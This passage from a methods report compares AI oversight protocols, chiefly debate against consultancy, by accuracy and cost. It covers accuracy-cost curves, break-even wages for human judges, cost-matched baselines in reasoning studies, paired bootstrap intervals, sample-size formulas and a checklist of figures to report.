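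### The accuracy-cost curve

A protocol's cost and accuracy both depend on its settings, such as the number of rounds, the word limit and the number of drafts per speech. Its accuracy-cost curve shows the best accuracy it reaches at each cost. To draw the curve, a team runs the protocol with several combinations of settings on pilot questions and drops any combination that costs at least as much as another without being more accurate. It then tests the remaining combinations on new questions and plots those results.

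*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares the accuracy and cost of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. It joins the points on its curves with straight lines because a user can choose between two agents at random. The same works for oversight. Suppose one setting costs 10 cents a question and is right 66% of the time, and another costs 20 cents and is right 71% of the time. Using each on a random half of the questions costs 15 cents a question on average and gives 68.5% accuracy. The leaderboard's curves start at zero accuracy for zero cost, since nobody has to use an agent. If each question has two possible answers, an oversight curve starts at 50%, because guessing at random is right half the time and costs nothing.

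Two curves allow three kinds of comparison:

- accuracy at a fixed budget, which suits a team that knows what it can spend
- the cost of reaching a target accuracy, which suits a team that needs a certain reliability
- dominance, where one protocol is at least as accurate as the other, costs no more, and is strictly better on one of the two

The most useful result is dominance, where one protocol is more accurate and uses less of every resource. That protocol is the better choice whatever the resources cost. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) allows for noise by keeping an agent on the frontier (the set of agents worth considering) unless another is significantly better on both accuracy and cost. Higher spending often doesn't improve accuracy. On average, fewer than a third of the models in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive model was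 on it in only one benchmark out of nine.

A token budget can be an average across trials or a ceiling on each task. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) re-examines an earlier study that matched reasoning tokens only on average, at about 4,800 per trial. In that study, the single agent took 7.2 turns and the centrally coordinated team took 27.7. The newer study caps the tokens generated for each task, warns the system when few remain and stops it when they run out. An average is suitable when one budget covers many questions, and a ceiling when each question has its own limit. A ceiling could cut off a debate before the last rebuttal, so the experts need the same kind of warning.

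### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each speech costs 10 cents, so a round of debate costs twice as much as a round of consultancy.

| Rounds | Debate: cost | Debate: accuracy | Consultancy: cost | Consultancy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 | 68% | $0.10 | 66% |
| 2 | $0.40 | 75% | $0.20 | 71% |
| 3 | $0.60 | 79% | $0.30 | 73% |
| 4 | $0.80 | 80% | $0.40 | 74% |
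| 6 | $1.20 | 80% | $0.60 | 74% |

With the same number of rounds, debate is always more accurate than consultancy, by two to six percentage points. But at 20 cents a question debate is less accurate, because that budget covers one round of debate (68%) or two of consultancy (71%). Debate is ahead by one point at 40 cents and by five at 60 cents.

Consultancy reaches 71% accuracy for 20 cents per question, while debate needs 40 cents to reach at least that accuracy. For 60 cents, debate reaches 79%, which consultancy never reaches. The better protocol therefore depends on the budget. A study that ran three rounds of each would report a six-point lead for debate, which would mislead a team with 20 cents to spend on each question.

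### Why accuracy per token misleads

Dividing accuracy by cost always favors the cheapest setting, because the ratio falls with every added round under both protocols. In the example, one round of consultancy yields 6.6 points of accuracy for each cent and three rounds of debate yield 1.3. But accuracy doesn't grow in proportion to spending, so six rounds of consultancy cannot give six times the 66% accuracy of one round. A free coin flip would rank above every protocol, since its ratio is infinite. Counting only the points above chance leaves the order of the two protocols unchanged, at 1.6 points for each cent against 0.5.

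*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a more careful ratio, the expected cost of getting one correct solution. It includes the cost of a human expert, so the figure stays finite when no model can solve the problem. This works when someone can recognise a correct solution, for example by running tests, and can retry until one appears. In oversight, the judge's verdict is the only check, so nobody knows which verdicts to redo. A coin flip also does well on this measure, because it gives some correct verdicts at no cost.

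The extra cost of each additional correct verdict is more informative. In the example, switching from three rounds of consultancy to three of debate costs 30 cents more per question and yields six more correct verdicts per hundred questions, or $5 per additional correct verdict. Debate is worth the money if a wrong verdict does more than $5 of damage.

### Prices and break-even points

For one question, the total cost is

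cost = *p*<sub>E</sub> · *E* + *p*<sub>J</sub> · *J* + *w* · *M*

where *E* is the number of expert tokens, *J* the number of judge tokens and *M* the number of human minutes, each multiplied by its price. If the experts are people, their minutes count too, at their own wage.

Each token term is a sum, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, price input and output separately and count a prompt once when a provider draws several samples from it. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) separates four kinds of token: new input, input written to a cache, input read back from the cache, and output. Cached input is so much cheaper than new input that two runs with similar token totals can differ several-fold in dollars. The unit also affects rankings. In *Holistic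 Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in tokens, but in only one when it was measured in dollars.

The price of human time can change the ranking even more. Suppose the costs in the invented example cover only tokens, and a human judge spends two minutes on each round at 50 cents a minute. That adds a dollar to each round, which then costs $1.20 in debate and $1.10 in consultancy. Consultancy now leads only at budgets from $1.10 to just under $1.20 and from $2.20 to just under $2.40, where the budget covers one more round of consultancy than of debate. Debate leads at every budget from $2.40 up.

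The break-even price is the one at which two protocols cost the same. If debate and consultancy reach the same accuracy, and debate uses more tokens but saves the judge time, the break-even wage per minute is

*w*\* = [*p*<sub>E</sub> (*E*<sub>D</sub> − *E*<sub>C</sub>) + *p*<sub>J</sub> (*J*<sub>D</sub> − *J*<sub>C</sub>)] ÷ (*M*<sub>C</sub> − *M*<sub>D</sub>)

where D stands for debate and C for consultancy. Debate is cheaper when the judge earns more than this. If token prices fall and wages do not, the break-even wage falls too.

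In Khan's settings, the extra cost of a debate over a consultancy depends heavily on caching. By the count given earlier, which leaves out hidden reasoning and scoring calls, a debate uses about 21,000 more expert tokens if the system processes each shared prompt once, and about a million more if it reprocesses the story for every draft. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the difference is 21 cents or about $10. Khan's judges earned $35 an hour, so a debate would have to save 22 seconds of the judge's time to cover its extra cost with caching, and 17 minutes without it. Saving 17 minutes is impossible, since the judges averaged only about nine minutes per verdict.

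Debate was also ten points more accurate with those judges. If the judge spent equal time on both protocols, each additional correct verdict would therefore cost about $2 in the first case and $100 in the second.

### The judge's score in the study by Michael and colleagues

Michael and colleagues built a price for length into their experiment. They scored each judge by

score = log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05 *t*

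where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* counts the times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right at once scores 0, and one who flips a coin at the start scores −1. The average was −0.89 for human debate and −1.24 for human consultancy. By this measure, the average consultancy judge would have done better to flip a coin.

Removing the penalty requires knowing *t*, which the paper does not report. It defines *t* as the number of continuations in one place and the number of turns in another, so *t* could equal the number of rounds or be one less. The team published the information that judges gained per round, in bits. A judge who starts at 50/50 has a log score of −1, and each bit gained raises it by one. This gives an estimate of the score without the penalty, and the gap between that estimate and the published score gives an approximate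 *t*.

| Sessions | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average score | Implied *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4 debate | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 | 4.0 |

The implied *t* is close to the number of rounds in three of the four rows. This is plausible because the judge takes a turn before the experts' first speeches, and that turn may already count as continuing. The human consultancy row does not fit, and rounding in the published figures cannot fully explain the mismatch.

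With *t* equal to the number of rounds, the average without the penalty is about −0.76 for debate and −1.04 for consultancy. Debate's lead shrinks from 0.35 to 0.29, so roughly four-fifths of it came from better probabilities and the rest from shorter sessions. For any penalty λ per round,

debate's lead ≈ 0.29 + 1.3 λ

since consultancies ran 1.3 rounds longer. The lead is positive at every penalty from zero upwards and grows with the penalty, which is dominance in practice. If *t* for human consultancy really was 5.6, the lead without the penalty falls to about 0.20 but grows faster with λ, so the ranking holds.

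Penalizing each speech instead of each round changes the comparison, since debates averaged 5.4 speeches and consultancies 4.0. Consultancy then overtakes debate once the penalty reaches about 0.20 per speech, but by that point both protocols score about −1.85, far worse than a coin flip, so neither is worth using. Debate beats a coin flip as long as the penalty per round is below about 0.09.

Consultancy scores low despite its 74% accuracy because the log score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who is right 74% of the time averages −0.83 if they always report 74% confidence, but −1.18 if they always report 95%. Part of debate's lead in this score is therefore better calibration, which matters if someone will act on the judge's probabilities, but much less if only the verdict counts.

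The calculation also reuses the original sessions, in which judges chose when to stop knowing that each round carried a 0.05 penalty. A different penalty would have changed how long they continued. The score also leaves out the experts' time. A debate needs two people who know the story, and reading one takes about 20 minutes at ordinary speed. The team spread out this reading time by having the same two or three readers cover several questions on a story.

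### What changed when reasoning studies matched costs

Researchers who try to make language models reason better have the same problem, since most of their methods make a model write more. Wang and colleagues compared several methods with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over a model's repeated answers. They allowed at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. This limit allowed 20 independent answers, a three-round debate among six copies of the model, or ten attempts with Reflexion, a method in which the model reflects on its mistakes and tries again. At matched budgets, self-consistency generally beat the other two on four of five datasets and equalled them on the fifth.

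The first round of that debate is the same as six independent answers, so the two curves coincide up to six calls. After that, self-consistency kept improving, while debate gained less and used more tokens per round. Tree of Thoughts, an elaborate method that searches through partial solutions, did beat self-consistency by a wide margin on a number puzzle with GPT-4 and a large budget, but lost to it with GPT-3.5.

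That study used 100 questions per dataset and gave no confidence intervals. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the comparison with intervals on small open models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each of 150 questions per benchmark, Mirzaei drew 16 independent answers, then repeatedly sampled from them to estimate the accuracy and cost of voting among 1 to 16 answers. Each method was then compared with voting at the same cost. The table gives the results for the smallest model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

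| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written per question | Voting at the same cost | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, reasoned step by step | 72.0% | 292 | 70.1% | +1.9 |
| Reflexion | 74.0% | 323 | 70.1% | +3.9 |
| Self-Refine (criticise and rewrite) | 72.0% | 1,784 | 78.3% | −6.3 |
| Eight answers, model picks the best | 71.3% | 2,369 | 79.1% | −7.7 |
| Debate among three copies | 74.0% | 2,539 | 79.2% | −5.2 |

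Debate ties for first place when accuracy is compared without regard to cost. At equal cost, it is five points behind voting, but that gap is not significant after correction for multiple tests. Only the eight-answer method's loss is. Reflexion remains in first place because the model judged its first answer correct every time and never reflected, which made the method equivalent to giving a single answer.

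Across all 36 comparisons, no method was significantly better than voting at the same cost, and ten were significantly worse. For the two smaller models, letting the model choose among its eight answers was 5 to 17 points worse than taking the most common one, but for the largest model the gap was two points or less and not significant. Mirzaei counted only the tokens a model writes as cost. Also counting the tokens it reads made choosing among eight answers look worse in every setting and widened its largest loss from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

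Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies of systems in which several models communicate. In 123 comparisons the system beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of those it did not beat a baseline that sampled several answers. In one audited study, which covered 14 pairings of model and benchmark, debate scored 71.5% on average against 67.0% for a single answer, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. Voting on the debaters' first answers, given before they had read each other's, scored 74.7%.

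That vote uses less compute than the debate because it stops after the first round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi draws a general rule from cases like this. A system can be credited with a gain only if the baseline uses at least as much of the matched resources as the system does. Ruling out a gain requires only a baseline that uses no more than the system, so teams don't have to match resources exactly. By this standard, debate's lead in Khan's main experiment does not establish a gain at equal expert compute, because the consultancies drew half as many drafts.

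Simple baselines do not always perform best. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) gave three reasoning models budgets from zero to 24,000 tokens on competition mathematics and found that self-consistency brought little improvement, especially for two of them. The researchers suspect that the way they extracted the final answers explains this result. Other studies are too small to show which method is best. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a version with an added critic scored highest on 80 online shopping tasks, with 0.267 against 0.245 for a single agent, but the difference could be due to chance and the critic version used more calls.

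None of these methods has a weaker judge, so their rankings don't carry over to oversight. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when every participant reads the same material, messages between them cannot add information about the answer. But a judge who has not read the story gains information from a debate about it. When the judge can read everything the experts can, the experts can still save the judge work or point out a mistake, so the fair baseline is again a judge working alone on the same budget.

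### Paired questions and the sample a five-point gap needs

Two curves can differ by chance at any budget, so each comparison needs a confidence interval. Running both protocols on the same questions narrows the interval, because a hard question then lowers both scores. A question affects the difference only when exactly one protocol answers it correctly.

The paired bootstrap is the usual way to compute the interval. With 400 questions, a team draws 400 at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the protocols. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Elasky and colleagues used this method, as did Mirzaei. For an accuracy-cost curve, the team should recalculate costs as well as accuracies for each draw, since both vary between questions.

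When several judges answer the same question, as in Khan's main experiment, the team should draw whole questions with all their verdicts. The interval still accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. The same debates could go differently on a second run, and the team can measure that variation only by repeating some sessions.

The number of questions a study needs depends on how often the protocols disagree. Let *d* be the true gap in accuracy and *D* the share of questions that exactly one protocol gets right. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level,

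*n* ≈ 7.85 (*D* − *d*²) ÷ *d*²

For a gap of five points, this gives:

| Share of questions that exactly one protocol gets right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 460 |
| 25% | about 780 |
| 35% | about 1,090 |

The last row shows how many questions a study would need if the two protocols were 80% and 75% accurate and their results were unrelated, so pairing would bring no benefit. A study that used different questions for each protocol would need about 1,090 per protocol.

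Most debate experiments are smaller than this. Mirzaei states that 150 paired questions can typically detect differences of five to six points. The median standard error there was 2.6 points, so a true gap of that size would reach significance only a little more than half the time. A gap would have to be about seven points to reach significance 80% of the time.

Testing many settings or budgets also produces false positives. In Mirzaei's study, 15 of the 36 intervals excluded zero before correction for multiple comparisons. Ten comparisons remained significant after correction within each combination of model and benchmark, and two after correction across all 36. A team comparing accuracy-cost curves should therefore choose one or two budgets to test before it sees the results and treat the rest of the curve as descriptive.

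### Figures to report

Prices change and readers have different budgets, so a paper should report the quantities as well as the dollar totals. Others can redo the normalization if it gives:

- the accuracy of every setting tried, with the number of questions, and which questions the team used to choose settings
- the average expert tokens per question at each setting, split into new input, cached input, hidden reasoning and other output, and including discarded drafts and scoring calls
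- the judge's tokens, split the same way, with the number of verdicts per question
- the active human minutes per question, separately for judges and any human experts
- the prices used, their date and the exact model versions
- any cap on spending, whether it applied to each question or on average, and the share of sessions that reached it
- for each resource, whether the team held it equal, matched it roughly, or only measured it
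- a data file with one line per session, giving the question, protocol, setting, verdict, stated confidence and quantities used
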